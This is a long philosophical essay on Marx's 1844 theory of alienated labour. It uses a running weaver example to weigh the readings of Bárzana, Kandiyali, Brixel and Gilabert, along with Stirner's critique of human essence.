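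The decades after Marx wrote are the hardest for his account to explain. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 90 per cent between 1840 and 1900, and real wages rose by 123 per cent. In Allen's model, this happened because saving out of profits continued until the capital stock caught up with the new technology, after which wages rose in line with output. So although the weaver in the illustration loses when her employer keeps part of the proceeds to buy machines, the same process eventually raised her grandchildren's pay.

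### If wages rise

Marx writes that rising wages presuppose the accumulation of capital, and so set the product of labour against the worker "as something ever more alien to him". Suppose a new loom raises what a weaver adds from £10 a week to £15, and her employer raises her pay from £6 to £9. She still gets 60 per cent of what she adds, but he now keeps £6 a week instead of £4, and can buy another £200 loom after thirty-four weeks rather than fifty.

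Two of the three claims in "alien power" still hold here. The looms belong to someone else, and they are there whether the weaver likes it or not. The third claim, that they work against her, is harder to defend because she now eats better because of them. Marx can still say that she depends on whoever owns the looms, since she cannot weave without one and must accept the owner's terms to use it.

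But this dependence need not deepen as capital grows. Marx says that in a growing economy employers compete with one another and "the demand for workers exceeds their supply". A weaver whom three mills want to hire can leave any one of them. He expected this to be temporary, because large capitalists would ruin small ones until the few left hardly competed for workers. This prediction about the number of employers can hold in one trade or decade and fail in another.

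So the argument still applies to a prosperous weaver, but it cannot show that the looms must make her miserable. The power the looms give their owner over her depends on what she can do if she refuses his offer. A weaver with savings and another job to go to is in a much stronger position than the people in Buret's reports.

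## Why does Marx say that work, human nature and other people become alien too?

In *Estranged Labour*, Marx argues that the worker could not face his product as a stranger if he were not already estranging himself from himself while making it, because the product is "but the summary of the activity". The idea is roughly that if a mill owner owns the cloth from the moment the weaver makes it, he must already have had a claim on her weaving. From there, Marx argues that workers also become estranged from their human nature and from one another.

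### Whose activity is it?

Bárzana fills in the inference with his example of a carpenter who works on someone else's oak. The owner lets the carpenter use the wood and tools only because the carpenter has sold him the afternoon and so cannot spend it as he pleases. Bárzana connects this with Hegel, who used *Entäusserung* as a legal term for sale and held that people can sell only what is external to them. A wage worker sells her own activity, so she has to treat it as external.

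This works for the mill, but a worker can lose the product more completely than she loses the activity. When a weaver works at home with a merchant's yarn, the merchant owns the cloth from the start, but she decides when to begin and when to stop. If she moves to a mill with a bell and an overseer, her work becomes more alien to her, though she doesn't own the cloth in either place.

Marx then says that the worker is unhappy in his work, which wears out his body and ruins his mind, and that he feels at home only when he is not working. His labour is forced, because he does it only to satisfy needs outside it, and people avoid such labour "like the plague" as soon as nothing compels them to do it. Finally, the work is not his own, and "in it he belongs, not to himself, but to another".

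The passage does not separate misery, compulsion and the fact that the activity belongs to someone else, though these can occur separately. A smallholder who digs a frozen field because she will otherwise go hungry is miserable and has no choice, but her work is her own. A weaver with savings who takes a job at the mill because she likes being around the other workers is neither miserable nor forced, but the owner decides what she weaves, how fast she weaves it and when she may stop.

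Marx's wording suggests that the misery results from the alienation. He begins by saying that labour is external to the worker and introduces the unhappiness with "therefore". Bárzana concludes that suffering is part of how alienated labour appears, and that wage labour is alienated however much the worker enjoys it. This reading doesn't fit the text perfectly, since Marx also lists belonging to another person among the ways in which the external character of labour "appears". But when he sums up, he first says that the activity does not belong to the worker, and then mentions the suffering. Misery and alienation should also be kept apart because, if misery were the whole complaint, an employer could meet it with shorter hours and better light without giving up any control.

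Marx compares the activity of work, as well as its product, to religion, in which believers' own imagination acts on them as if it came from a god or a devil. But believers don't realise that the activity is their own, whereas a weaver knows that she is doing the work and that the overseer sets the pace.

As a result, the worker feels free only in what Marx calls her animal functions, such as eating, drinking and having children, or at most in her home and her clothes. He grants that these functions are genuinely human too, but says they become merely animal when a person has nothing else to live for.

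### Bees, beavers and weavers

Marx calls this a loss of human nature because of his view of what human beings are. He takes the term species-being from Feuerbach, who thought people differ from animals because they can think about their own species. Marx adds that people show this ability in what they make. Bees, beavers and ants also build things, but a beaver builds only what it or its young immediately need, and only in the way beavers do. People go on making things when they need nothing, and Marx thinks they "truly" produce only then. They also care whether the result is beautiful, and they can work to the standard of any species, as a carpenter does when he makes a hive to suit bees and a stable to suit horses.

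All living things depend on nature, but a beaver uses a few materials and people can use almost any. Marx therefore calls nature the human being's "inorganic body". A weaver needs air, wool and firewood as much as she needs her lungs, although they are outside her skin. Plants, stones and light also feed people's minds, as subjects of science and art. Bárzana remarks that a beaver will never take an interest in soil and use what it learns to improve its dam. He treats the growth of industry as evidence that human beings have no fixed range of things they can understand and use.

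Marx says that an animal is one with its life activity, while a person can stand back from what she is doing and make it an object of her will. He thinks this ability makes her activity free. Bárzana points out that it also makes wage labour possible. A weaver can sell her day because she can treat her weaving as something separate from herself, which a beaver cannot do with its dam-building. Marx complains of a reversal in which people use the consciousness that makes them free to turn their activity into a mere means of staying alive.

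A beaver also keeps the dam it builds, whereas the weaver goes home without the cloth she made or the wool she made it from. Marx says her advantage over animals, that she can make use of all nature, has become a disadvantage because she possesses none of it.

There is an obvious objection, which is that nearly everyone works in order to eat. A farmer who ploughs her own field does so to stay alive, and Marx does not want to say that she has lost her humanity. His answer is in the notes he made on the economist James Mill in the same year. Marx, in *Comments on James Mill, Éléments D'économie Politique*, imagines an early condition in which each person produces for his own needs and barters only what is left over. His labour keeps him alive, but it is also "the manifestation of his individual existence". As people come to produce for exchange, earning gradually becomes the only point of the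 work, until it is "quite accidental and inessential" whether they enjoy it or use their abilities in it. So work may be a means of living, provided that it is not merely that. (The early condition is a fiction. Human beings have always depended on one another's work, and at best a household or a village could have lived in this way.)

Marx also says that wage labour turns the life of the species into a means for the life of the individual, which is harder to follow. Bárzana notes that the word for species, which first meant a kind, as beavers are a kind, now seems to mean society as a whole. He suggests that the two meanings are connected because animals get their way of life from their species, while people, who are no longer bound to such a pattern, get theirs from the society they help to produce. He admits that Marx never spells this out. If he is right, the weaver has lost touch with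 her species-being when the combined effort of shepherds, spinners, dyers and carters matters to her only because it pays her wage.

### Other people

That is close to alienation from other people, which Marx calls an "immediate consequence" of everything he has said so far. Each person comes to see others by "the standard and the relationship in which he finds himself as a worker". The weaver, who wants £6 for her work, sees the woman at the next loom as someone who might do it for £5. The owner sees both of them as a weekly cost. They may all get on well, but their positions still oblige them to see each other in these terms.

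Marx gives the subject only a few lines before he asks who owns the worker's activity. He says far more in the notes on Mill, where there is no employer and two people exchange things they have made. Mill had written that people make more of something than they want for themselves only because they want something else in return. Marx praises the "cynical acumen" of this analysis and accepts it as a description of exchange between owners of private property, but he denies that it describes human beings as such.

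Suppose a baker bakes more bread than he can eat because he needs cloth, and a weaver with her own loom wants some of the bread. "I have produced for myself and not for you," Marx has each of them say. To the baker, the extra loaves are only a way to get cloth. The weaver's hunger gives him power over her but gives her no claim on the bread, and if she has no cloth to offer, her hunger has no effect on him. Marx adds that the two can communicate only through their goods, so if she simply asked for a loaf as one human being to another, she would feel ashamed and the baker would think her impudent or mad.

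He thinks lending is worse, because it looks like trust. A rich man lends to a poor man whom he considers honest and hard-working. The poor man's virtues serve as security for the loan, and his death would be the worst outcome for the lender, who would lose both the capital and the interest. "Credit is the economic judgment on the morality of a man," Marx writes. This is a better example than the baker, because the lender takes a close interest in the other man's character and health, but only for the sake of his own money. Selling works in a similar way. In the third manuscript, Marx writes that under private property everyone tries to create a new need in someone else, and so to gain "an alien power" over him.

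Marx goes too far when he also says that there is an intention to plunder and deceive behind every exchange. A baker who wants his customers to come back has selfish reasons to be honest, and plenty of bakers like feeding people. But Marx's argument does not depend on this claim. Even a kind baker has to charge, because if he gave bread to everyone who was hungry he would soon have no shop. So the needs of people who cannot pay count for very little in his business.

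Marx then asks his reader to suppose "that we had carried out production as human beings". The weaver would enjoy making a blanket and would see something of her own personality in it. When the baker slept under it, she would also enjoy knowing that she had met another person's need. He would recognise her as someone who supplied what he lacked, so she would know she had a place in his thoughts and his love. Because her work had helped him to live his life, she would have acted as the communal being that Marx believes people are. Their products would be "so many mirrors in which we saw reflected our essential nature".

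### Being needed

Kandiyali's *The Importance of Others* (2020) bases its account of unalienated work on this passage. Jon Elster, who wrote on Marx in the 1980s, had described Marx's ideal as the full and free use of each individual's abilities. Kandiyali points out that this definition leaves out everyone else. He thinks Marx believed that people realise themselves by providing others with what they need to do the same. Unlike Aristotle, who held that work for other people's needs was ignoble and used up the leisure that virtue requires, Marx saw it as part of the good life. On Kandiyali's reading, it would therefore be a loss if God rained down manna and nobody had to produce anything for anyone.

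He explains what Marx means by saying that two people complete each other. If I make something partly to meet your need, I achieve that aim only when you use it, so you finish my work for me. You cannot meet all your needs alone, and what I make helps you reach your own ends. Kandiyali adds that you know I made it for you, and that I know you appreciate it.

His main example is a doctor who finds medicine absorbing and also wants her patients to get better. A patient who sees this is grateful to her, and his gratitude gives her a further satisfaction. Another doctor might treat his patients just as carefully because he wants money and a reputation. They may recover equally well, but Kandiyali thinks that his work lacks something it would need in order to be fully unalienated. Work of that kind meets five conditions:

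1. It exercises and develops the worker's own abilities.
2. It satisfies someone else's need.
3. The worker intends it to satisfy that need.
4. The other person uses the result and appreciates it.
5. The worker does it freely.

Most work meets some of these conditions and fails others, so alienation becomes a matter of degree. A sculptor who never shows her work may do it freely and with great skill, but she satisfies nobody else's need. Washing dishes develops no talents, yet Kandiyali does not call it alienated if people do it freely for others who are grateful. This distinction between drudgery and alienated labour matters for Marx's hopes, because a society might get rid of alienation even if some drudgery remained.

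Good intentions are not enough either. Kandiyali imagines factory workers who come to enjoy serving their customers while nothing else about the factory changes. They would still be doing stultifying work because they had to. Marx made the same point against Max Stirner, who thought workers would suffer less from the division of labour if they knew how to make the whole product. Marx replied that a man who makes pinheads all day would get little comfort from knowing how to make a pin.

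The doctor is a convenient example, as Kandiyali realises, because she meets her patients and can ask them what is wrong. A weaver whose cloth goes to Hamburg never meets the people who wear it. She learns what they want through prices and orders, and Kandiyali leaves open whether a society could keep this information without the selfish motives that go with it. Her buyers also can't easily thank her. On his definition, this makes her a little more alienated than she would be if they knew of her and were grateful, which seems harsh, since their thoughtlessness is not her fault. But Marx could accept this, because alienation between people concerns their relation, which either side can damage.

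### One condition or several?

Marx presents the forms of alienation as if each followed from the others. He says he will use alienation from the product and the activity to "deduce" alienation from species-being. But the examples so far suggest that one form can occur without another, since a worker may enjoy an activity that belongs to her employer, and a baker who owns his shop may see his customers only as a source of money.

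Gilabert (2020), in *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity*, calls Marx's list "somewhat confused". He objects that species-being is more general than the other items and should not be listed beside them, and that alienation from other people covers several different things. He replaces the list with six conditions, including domination by others, lack of control over production, stunted talents and lack of recognition. Any one of them can occur alone. His checklist is clearer, but it drops Marx's claim that the forms belong together.

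The philosopher Pascal Brixel tries to defend that claim in *The Unity of Marx's Concept of Alienated Labor* (2024). He thinks Marx meant to explain why the forms of alienation occur together, as a doctor explains a patient's fatigue, shortness of breath and fever by diagnosing influenza. On Brixel's reading, the underlying cause is labour that does not belong to the worker. On the usual reading, the forms have in common only that they fall short of an ideal of human work, which Brixel compares to telling the patient only that all three symptoms are kinds of ill health.

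Brixel holds that labour is alienated insofar as the worker does it for an incentive and not for the sake of its product. Suppose a bricklayer lays bricks both to build a wall and to earn a wage. Laying bricks helps to build the wall whatever anyone else wants, but it earns her a wage only because somebody has decided to pay her to get the bricks laid. This makes the wage an incentive, and the threat of a beating is an incentive for the same reason.

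Someone who cleans toilets only for the money might as well flip burgers or walk dogs, because the cleaning itself serves the ends of whoever pays her, not her own. Brixel illustrates this with a Wikipedia sentence stating that Walter Chrysler constructed the Chrysler Building in New York. This is absurd if taken literally, since other people put it up, but they were carrying out his purpose. To the extent that they worked only for their wages, neither the work nor the tower was fully theirs.

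The other features follow from working only for an incentive. Such work is unfulfilling in one basic respect, because the only aim the worker achieves is getting paid. It is not fully free, because it expresses another person's will. It also falls short of what Marx regarded as distinctively human, which is to carry out one's own purposes in the world. And if I cook you a meal only for your money, I use your hunger to get something for myself. Brixel finds further support in lectures Marx wrote in 1847, where a silk weaver produces only wages for himself, and his life begins when the work stops, "at table, in the public house, in bed".

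This one idea explains a great deal, and it applies to the baker as well as to the mill. The step to other people is the most doubtful. Brixel says that the cook uses the diner as a mere means, in the sense Kant condemned. But Kant's usual examples are coercion and deception, and a diner who agrees to the price and gets a good dinner has suffered neither. Brixel replies that Marx was making Kant's principle stricter. That may be so, but then someone who rejects the stricter principle will not agree that ordinary selling estranges people.

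Bárzana objects that this approach makes alienation depend on whether workers can relate to their work in the right way. An employer could then try to end it by turning tasks into games, or by offering yoga sessions that remind staff that "the journey is the destination". Brixel partly answers this by saying that the motive itself matters, so a worker who doesn't mind working only for money is still alienated. He adds that Marx thought these motives unavoidable in a capitalist economy, because a labour market works only if people respond to wages. Still, he accepts that if a capitalist economy could somehow do without such motives, it could also do without alienated labour.

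Bárzana's own account starts from who owns the activity and the materials. He reads each form of alienation as a precondition of the one before it. The worker can lose his product only if his activity is not his own. He can sell his activity only if he is a species-being, a being who can treat his activity as an object. And he can be alienated from his species-being, which by now means society as a whole, only if people are alienated from one another. Bárzana takes this last form to be a division between people who work without owning and owners who don't work. But that division exists because the owners have cut the workers off from the land, the wool and the looms, so the argument returns to ownership, where it began.

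Because the argument returns to its starting point, Bárzana describes alienation as a process that sustains itself, with each part depending on the others like the organs of a body. The weaver's work pays for the new loom, and the loom makes it harder for her to refuse the next day's work. Each round begins with more capital than the last, so he prefers to call it a spiral. No single form of alienation is the root, so he doubts that changing any one of them would be enough. He cites Marx's rejection of a "vulgar" communism that demands only equality, under which private property would still govern everyone.

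The spiral explains why people go on taking work that does not serve their own ends, which Brixel's account leaves out. But its deductions are not equally strong. The step from the product to the activity is convincing for wage workers. The step to species-being shows only that the weaver can stand back from what she does, not that she has lost anything. The loss enters the argument only when the word "species" changes its meaning. Bárzana also narrows alienation between people to the division between classes. The baker and the weaver with her own loom fall outside that division, since each of them both works and owns the product, yet Marx describes them as estranged.

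### A chemist who loves her job

Imagine a chemist who earns £150,000 a year looking for a malaria treatment at a drug company. She would rather do this than anything else. The company owns every compound she makes, and it can close the project at any time.

Marx did not have someone like her in mind when he wrote, in the notes on Mill, that under private property his activity is "hateful to me, a torment". She does not feel this way about her work. If alienation were misery, she would clearly not be alienated.

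Brixel thinks the answer depends on what she loves. If she wants the treatment to exist, the product of her work motivates her, and the work is to that extent her own. Or she may enjoy difficult chemistry and not much care whether it leads to a medicine or a shampoo. Brixel grants that skilled work can be fulfilling in this way even when the worker does it for pay, but he thinks it lacks the more basic satisfaction of achieving something she set out to achieve. She most likely has several motives, including her salary. Brixel says such work is unalienated in one respect and alienated in another, as when someone does a worthwhile thing partly to escape punishment.

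Asking whether the chemist would stay without her salary is a poor way to find out how much it matters, because she has rent to pay. Even a volunteer in a nursing home would have to stop coming if she could not afford to eat. The salary may only be what allows the chemist to do the work, and not her reason for doing it. A better test would be to offer her twice as much to develop a product she considers useless. If she accepts without much regret, her work at the drug company was not very different from cleaning toilets for the money, but if she refuses, it was largely her own.

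Bárzana would say that her labour is alienated because she has sold her working time, whether or not she enjoys it. This sounds too blunt, but it becomes more plausible if the company closes her project because people with malaria cannot pay enough. She still wants the treatment to exist, but she has to work on something else. Until then, her purpose and the company's had coincided by chance. Marx's word "accidental", from the notes on Mill, fits her better than his remarks about torment, because her work only happened to be the realisation of her abilities as well.

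On the other hand, Bárzana gives the same answer for the chemist as for a weaver in 1844, although their situations are very different. The chemist has savings and can find another job, although she cannot take the compound with her. He could say that the harm lies in the process as a whole, in which her discoveries add to the capital of a company that then decides which diseases are worth treating. This gives people with malaria a reason to object, and it gives her one too if she cares about them. If she only cares about the chemistry and the salary, it is much less clear why she should mind.

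Her work on malaria was mostly unalienated by Kandiyali's conditions. It used her abilities and she meant it to meet a serious need, although few patients would have known her name and she could not choose the project. Suppose the company now moves her to a treatment for hair loss, which she thinks trivial, and she still enjoys the laboratory. She uses her abilities as much as before, but she no longer works in order to help anyone. If she stays for the salary, Brixel and Bárzana will both call her work alienated, though for Bárzana the move changed nothing essential about it.

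## Who or what is the alien power?

A manager moved the chemist from malaria to hair loss, and she may reasonably blame him. He can reply that the shareholders would have replaced him if he had kept paying for a medicine that patients could not afford. The shareholders can reply that otherwise they would have lost their money to a company with stricter managers. If all of them are telling the truth, it is hard to say whose power she faces. Marx gives two answers in 1844. In the section on estranged labour, the alien power is another human being. In the third manuscript, it is an "inhuman power" that rules everyone, including employers.

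### Gods, nature and other people

After describing the four forms of alienation, Marx asks to whom an alien product belongs, and he looks for the owner by elimination:

1. The worker's product is alien to him and confronts him as a power.
2. If it is alien to him, it belongs to some other being.
3. That being must be a god, nature or a human being.
4. The gods "on their own were never the lords of labor".
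5. Nature was never the lord of labour either.
6. So the product belongs to another human being, and "only man himself can be this alien power over man".

Marx grants that people in ancient Egypt, India and Mexico built temples in the service of the gods, and that the temples seemed to belong to the gods. But a god doesn't quarry stone or collect grain, so somebody must have given orders in the god's name. He thinks the same is true of religion generally, where a believer's estrangement from himself shows in his relation to a priest or another mediator. This is convincing about temples but less so about belief. A Protestant who reads her Bible alone can feel bound by God's commands without a priest, and on Feuerbach's account her own conscience binds her.

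Marx argues that the alien power cannot be nature, because it would be a contradiction for people to control nature better and better through industry while giving up more and more of what they made to please it. He is right that people don't produce goods for nature's benefit. But his argument is about who benefits from the product, and a thing can have power over people without benefiting from them. A drought can ruin a farmer although nobody gains by it. For the same reason, Marx is wrong to infer that work which torments the worker must give somebody else pleasure. The overseer may hate the mill as much as the weaver does, and the cloth may go unsold.

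The problem starts earlier, when Marx moves from "alien" to "belongs to some other being". The German word *fremd* means strange or foreign, but it is also the ordinary word for what belongs to somebody else, such as other people's money. If Marx means somebody else's, the step is true by definition, but he has assumed another owner from the start and only has to find out who it is. If he means strange and hostile, the step can fail. In a village of weavers who own their looms, each might weave more to earn more, with the result that the price of cloth halves and they are all ruined. The price results from what they did, none of them can change it, and it has made them poorer, but it belongs to nobody.

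The best defence of this step is Brixel's idea that work done for an incentive serves the ends of whoever offers it. In the village, that means the customers who pay the weavers. So the work always serves another person, but she need not be a master. A woman in Hamburg who buys the cloth at half price did not set the price and may never hear of the village. Brixel's account explains whose ends the work serves, but not what ruined the weavers.

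Marx's list of candidates also leaves out AI systems, which he could not have foreseen, and arrangements among people that nobody runs.

Marx's argument by elimination gives the right answer in a mill, where the law settles who owns the cloth and the looms, but anyone who worked there could have named the owner without it. The argument is more useful against economists who discuss wages, profit and rent as if these were facts about things. In *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, Kamenka (1962) regards it as Marx's great feat in the Manuscripts that he brings political economy back into ethics by reducing relations between things to their human content. Kamenka's point also holds for the price of cloth, which consists only of people buying and selling, but people can be related to each other without any of them being in charge of the relation.

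A slip of the pen shows how close the two ideas were for Marx. He writes that the worker relates to his product and his work as to alien and hostile *Menschen* ("men"), where his editors print *Mächte* ("powers"). The editors are probably right, because Marx goes on to add the worker's relation to other men as a further point.

### Does the owner have a master?

In the third manuscript, Marx gives a good example of an alien power that is really a person. He compares a cave with the cellar that a poor man rents in a modern city. The cave dweller feels as much at home as a fish in water, but the cellar "remains an alien power" to its tenant because it belongs to a stranger who watches him and will throw him out if he doesn't pay. The power is the landlord's, and it would be gone if he gave the tenant the cellar.

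Marx next writes that estrangement is also evident in everything being under "inhuman power", which he says "applies also to the capitalist". To explain, he compares two kinds of rich man. The spendthrift lives on rents or interest and treats other people's labour as prey for his appetites. He regards wealth as something to use up, so he "has not yet experienced wealth as an utterly alien power". The industrialist, who is sober and careful, also takes his pleasures, but he charges them to the business and spends on them only what his profits will replace. Marx says his pleasure is "subsumed under capital".

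Marx expected the spendthrift to become an industrialist because he thought industrial growth lowers the rate of interest. Suppose a gentleman has £10,000 and lives on £500 a year at 5 per cent. If the rate drops to 3 per cent, he receives £300. He can go on spending £500 and have nothing left after thirty-one years, or he can put his money into a mill and learn to watch his expenses, though nobody orders him to.

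Competition can put the same pressure on an owner even if interest rates don't behave as Marx predicted. Suppose one mill buys a new loom that lets a single weaver at £5 a week make what three weavers at £6 made before. A decent owner across the river would like to keep all his weavers at £6, but he now pays £18 in wages for cloth that costs his rival £5 in wages plus the price of the loom. He can buy the same loom and dismiss two weavers in three, or close and dismiss them all. The dismissals are his decision, although another owner would probably have made the same one.

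Now suppose that the weavers buy this second mill and share the proceeds equally. If the alien power was simply the owner's, they have got rid of it. But they still have to match the price of their rival's cloth, and they may have to vote to work longer hours or to dismiss some of their own number. Marx makes a similar point about the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who demanded equal wages. Marx thinks equal wages would only put everyone in the relation to labour that workers are already in, and "Society would then be conceived as an abstract capitalist."

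In a trade with many competing firms, then, the inhuman power explains more than the owner's power does. That doesn't excuse the owner, who often has some room to choose and may blame the market for his choices. He would have more room under the monopoly that Marx expected, since a mill owner with no rivals could pay £6 without losing orders. The power over the weaver would then become more personal again, and she would have more reason to blame the owner.

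### Owners at ease

In *The Holy Family*, Marx and Engels explicitly extend estrangement to the owners. Edgar Bauer had treated poverty and property as a single whole, and they reply that he must explain each side's place in it. They write that both classes present "the same human self-estrangement". But the owners feel "at ease and strengthened" in it, regard it as their own power, and gain from it "the semblance of a human existence", while the workers feel annihilated. Marx and Engels argue that wealth can survive only by maintaining a propertyless class, and that it develops towards its own end in a way that owners neither intend nor understand.

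It is not obvious what "the same" means here, since the owner has not lost his cloth and nobody tells him when to start work. Mészáros (1970), in *Marx's Theory of Alienation*, takes Marx to mean that "man" has split into the property owner and the wage worker, so that under capitalism a complete human being exists only in these two opposed forms. Roughly, the weaver works looms that belong to an owner who does not work them. Marx's portrait of the spendthrift adds a more particular point, that someone who sees other people only as a means to his own whims has a low opinion of human beings, of whom he is one.

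This explains how a comfortable owner might be missing something. But it uses one word for very different situations, since the split leaves one side with the looms and the other at risk of starving. Marx seems to have known this. In the last lines of the first manuscript, he notes that the non-worker "does everything against the worker which the worker does against himself" but does not do to himself what he does to the worker. An owner who dislikes being subject to the price of cloth can also sell the mill, a way out that his weavers lack.

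### Fetishism

A fetish, in the original sense, is an object that people worship because they believe it has powers of its own. In the third manuscript, Marx uses the word for nations that are "still dazzled by the sensuous glitter of precious metals" and worship metal money. He also describes a saver who gives up the theatre, the dance hall and the public house, and writes that "all the things which you cannot do, your money can do". The saver resembles Feuerbach's believers, who deny themselves what they attribute to God, except that the saver's money really can buy what he gives up.

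Feuerbach's God is a fetish in the wider sense of a human creation that dominates the people who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers in the traditions of Hegel and Marx have described religion, the state and private property in this way, and that Marx sometimes treats fetishism as the mark of modern society, in which things rule over people as other people did in earlier ages. A serf knew which lord he worked for, but the weavers in the village cannot name anyone who halved the price of their cloth, and they are likely to talk about the fall in price as they would about the weather. The *Communist Manifesto* compares modern society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up.

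A fetish is supposed only to *appear* independent of its makers. The price of cloth depends on people in general, because there would be no price if they all stopped trading. But it really is independent of any one weaver, who cannot raise it by understanding where it comes from. People make the mistake Marx has in mind when they go from "I can't change this" to "nobody made this", or when they say a loom put weavers out of work, although the loom does nothing until somebody buys it and runs it.

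Much alienation does not involve this mistake, or any runaway creation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of people estranged from the natural world. Nature is not a human product that has escaped human control, and people are more likely to treat it ruthlessly than to be its slaves. The weaver at the mill with a bell and an overseer is another example, because her work belongs to someone else and she can see who gives the orders. So workers can be alienated without fetishism where the alien power is the owner's. Fetishism becomes important where the power comes from everyone's dealings together and belongs to no one in particular.

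### Which came first?

The owner's existence needs explaining as well as his power over the weaver. Marx says that the worker produces the owner. In estranged labour, the worker "creates the domination of the person who does not produce", and private property is therefore "the product, the result, the necessary consequence, of alienated labor". Marx insists on this point, and *Marx's First Critique of Political Economy* counts eight comments on the relation of private property in the first manuscript and two more in the second.

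But the weaver sells her labour only because other people own the wool and the looms. Marx says that private property is also "the means by which labor alienates itself", and he arrived at alienated labour by starting from the economists' account of private property. So private property and alienated labour each seem to need the other to exist first.

Part of the circularity is only apparent. People often discover a cause from its effect, as when someone sees smoke and infers a fire, so Marx can start from property and conclude that labour explains it without arguing in a circle. He makes the same claim about religion, where the gods were originally "not the cause but the effect of man's intellectual confusion".

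Marx also writes that "later this relationship becomes reciprocal". This accounts for any mill that is already running, where alienated labour and private property reinforce each other in the spiral that Bárzana describes. It doesn't explain the first round, before anyone had paid for anyone else's loom.

Bárzana thinks alienated labour began when one group cut another off from nature and forced its members to sell their labour. He sees this as an anticipation of *Capital*, where Marx describes an "original accumulation" that had to precede capitalist production. As history this is the most believable reply, but it doesn't fit Marx's wording very well. If the land had to be taken first, then some people's property caused other people's alienated labour, and Marx says the reverse. Bárzana answers that taking the land was itself the start of alienation between people. That is a fair use of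 the word, but it makes the start of alienation and the start of private property the same event, so neither can explain the other.

The notes on James Mill suggest that alienated labour began differently, in the slow change from barter to working for an income. Brixel calls the labour of the first barterers "proto-alienated" because each produces only for himself. On this account, people could come to treat their work as a mere means of earning before there were any employers, so alienated labour would come before private property in the sense of owning what other people work with. This reply best preserves Marx's order, but it explains only why a weaver might think of her work as something to sell, not how she came to have no loom. It also relies on an imaginary early condition, although Marx begins the section on estranged labour by mocking economists who retreat to "a fictitious primordial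 condition".

Mészáros looks for the answer in history as a whole, and in Marx's view that alienation was a stage people had to pass through. In the third manuscript, Marx writes that "human life required private property for its realisation" and now requires the abolition of private property. This may explain why he did not regard alienation as a mere misfortune. But even if alienation was historically necessary, that does not tell us who or what brought it about.

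These replies conflict because Marx wanted the separation of worker and capitalist to follow from the way people work. In the third manuscript he complains that the economists imagine a paradise in which every worker was his own capitalist, and then treat the separation of the two as an accident from outside. But the most likely explanation of why some people ended up with nothing to sell but their labour is the seizure of land by force, which looks very much like such an accident.

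Marx comes closest to an answer when he says he has already gone "a long way" by asking about labour instead of property. He argues that people who speak of private property think of something external to human beings, whereas people who speak of labour are dealing with human beings directly, and that the new question "already contains its solution". This suggests where to look for an explanation, but it doesn't explain how, for example, a weaver's grandparents lost their looms.

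## Does the theory depend on a doubtful idea of human nature?

How the weaver's grandparents lost their looms explains how she came to be separated from the looms, but it doesn't show that the separation is bad for her. Separation can be harmless, as when a boxer has no fellow feeling for her opponent. To show that the weaver's case is different, Marx has to say what she properly belongs with. In 1844 he seems to answer that people are by nature free, conscious makers, and that a life of tying threads for wages cuts them off from that nature.

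Whether a theorist finds alienation in a society can depend on her view of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alienation describes two imaginary theorists, Katerina and Laura, who study a society whose institutions discourage cooperation. Both hold that a separation is harmful if it frustrates human nature. Katerina believes that people are cooperative by nature, so she finds alienation everywhere. Laura does not believe this, and she sees people living in a way that suits them. They could study the society for years without settling their disagreement, because they already agree about what happens there.

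Even if Marx is right that only humans make things freely, that doesn't show that free making is valuable. Only humans forge signatures, too, and nobody thinks a life without forgery is stunted. Marx needs another reason to value free making.

### A new god called Man

The Berlin schoolteacher Max Stirner (1806–1856) raised the objection before anyone outside Marx's household could have read the Manuscripts. His book is dated 1845 but was widely available by November 1844, about three months after Marx stopped writing the Manuscripts. Stirner's main target was Feuerbach, from whom Marx had taken the idea of species-being.

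Feuerbach had argued that God was people's own essence and that they should reclaim it. In *The Ego and His Own*, Stirner replies that a person's essence is not the person. He argues that a standard people can fail to meet has the same authority over them whether they place it in heaven and call it God or place it inside themselves and call it Man. "I am neither God nor Man," he writes, and he complains that Feuerbach splits each person into an essential self and an inessential one.

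The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Stirner* explains why Stirner thought the new master, Man, was stricter than God. Only believers had to obey God, but Man has a claim on everybody, and people find it harder to escape their own conscience than a God above them. If a weaver would rather gossip than develop her powers, a priest would once have called her a sinner. A humanist now calls her less than fully human, and leaving the church doesn't free her from that judgment.

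The philosophers around Stirner also disagreed about what human nature was. Arnold Ruge, Marx's fellow editor in Paris, identified it with citizenship, the socialist Moses Hess with labour, and Bruno Bauer with critical thought. Stirner cared more about the error they shared, but their differences are also a problem. Each man found in human nature something he already cared about, and Marx may have done the same when he chose labour.

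In a printed reply, translated on the LSR project's website, Feuerbach says that qualities lose their godliness and become ordinary human properties when people take them back from God. This answer is partly fair, since I can admire my neighbour's courage without worshipping it. But Feuerbach also wanted love of other people to become the highest law, and Stirner was objecting to having a highest law.

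Stirner has trouble keeping to his own objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reading on which he keeps an ideal of character, an egoist who must resist outside powers and stay detached enough from his own thoughts and feelings that none of them enslaves him. That sounds like a demanding calling, though Stirner denied that people have callings. He also keeps the idea that people's own creations rule them. He regards language and standards of reasoning as human products that now oppress their makers, and he argues that if I must obey today what I willed yesterday, my own creation has become my "commander". This idea requires only a person who wants to do something and is blocked by something she made, not a human essence.

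### A nature without a pattern

In the spring of 1845 Marx himself turned against the idea of a fixed human essence. In his sixth thesis on Feuerbach he denies that this essence is something abstract inside each individual and says it is the whole set of social relations. Stirner's book, published some months earlier, was important in Marx's development, though the thesis does not mention it. Marx and Engels later attacked Stirner at enormous length in *The German Ideology*. They joke that French and English businessmen complain about markets and trade crises, whereas the German petty bourgeois, who has taken part in all this only in his head, imagines that his cause is freedom and truth, and "our German school-teacher" believes him. The joke does not address Stirner's point about essences, which Marx had by then partly accepted.

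Taken literally, the sixth thesis on Feuerbach would rule out alienation from species-being. If a person is nothing more than her social relations, a weaver in a mill has the nature of a mill hand and can't be estranged from it, and every society suits its members perfectly. Marx can hardly have wanted that conclusion. He more likely meant that what people can become depends on the society and period they live in.

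The standard then changes over history. Wood has suggested that one could judge the scale of alienation by the gap between the lives a society's productive powers would allow and the lives its producers lead. By this measure, a weaver in 1844, when machines might have shortened everybody's working day, is more alienated than a medieval weaver who worked just as long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the measure would be hard to apply to real societies. Anyone using it also needs a view about which possibilities matter, because the industry that could have shortened the working day could also produce longer-range artillery.

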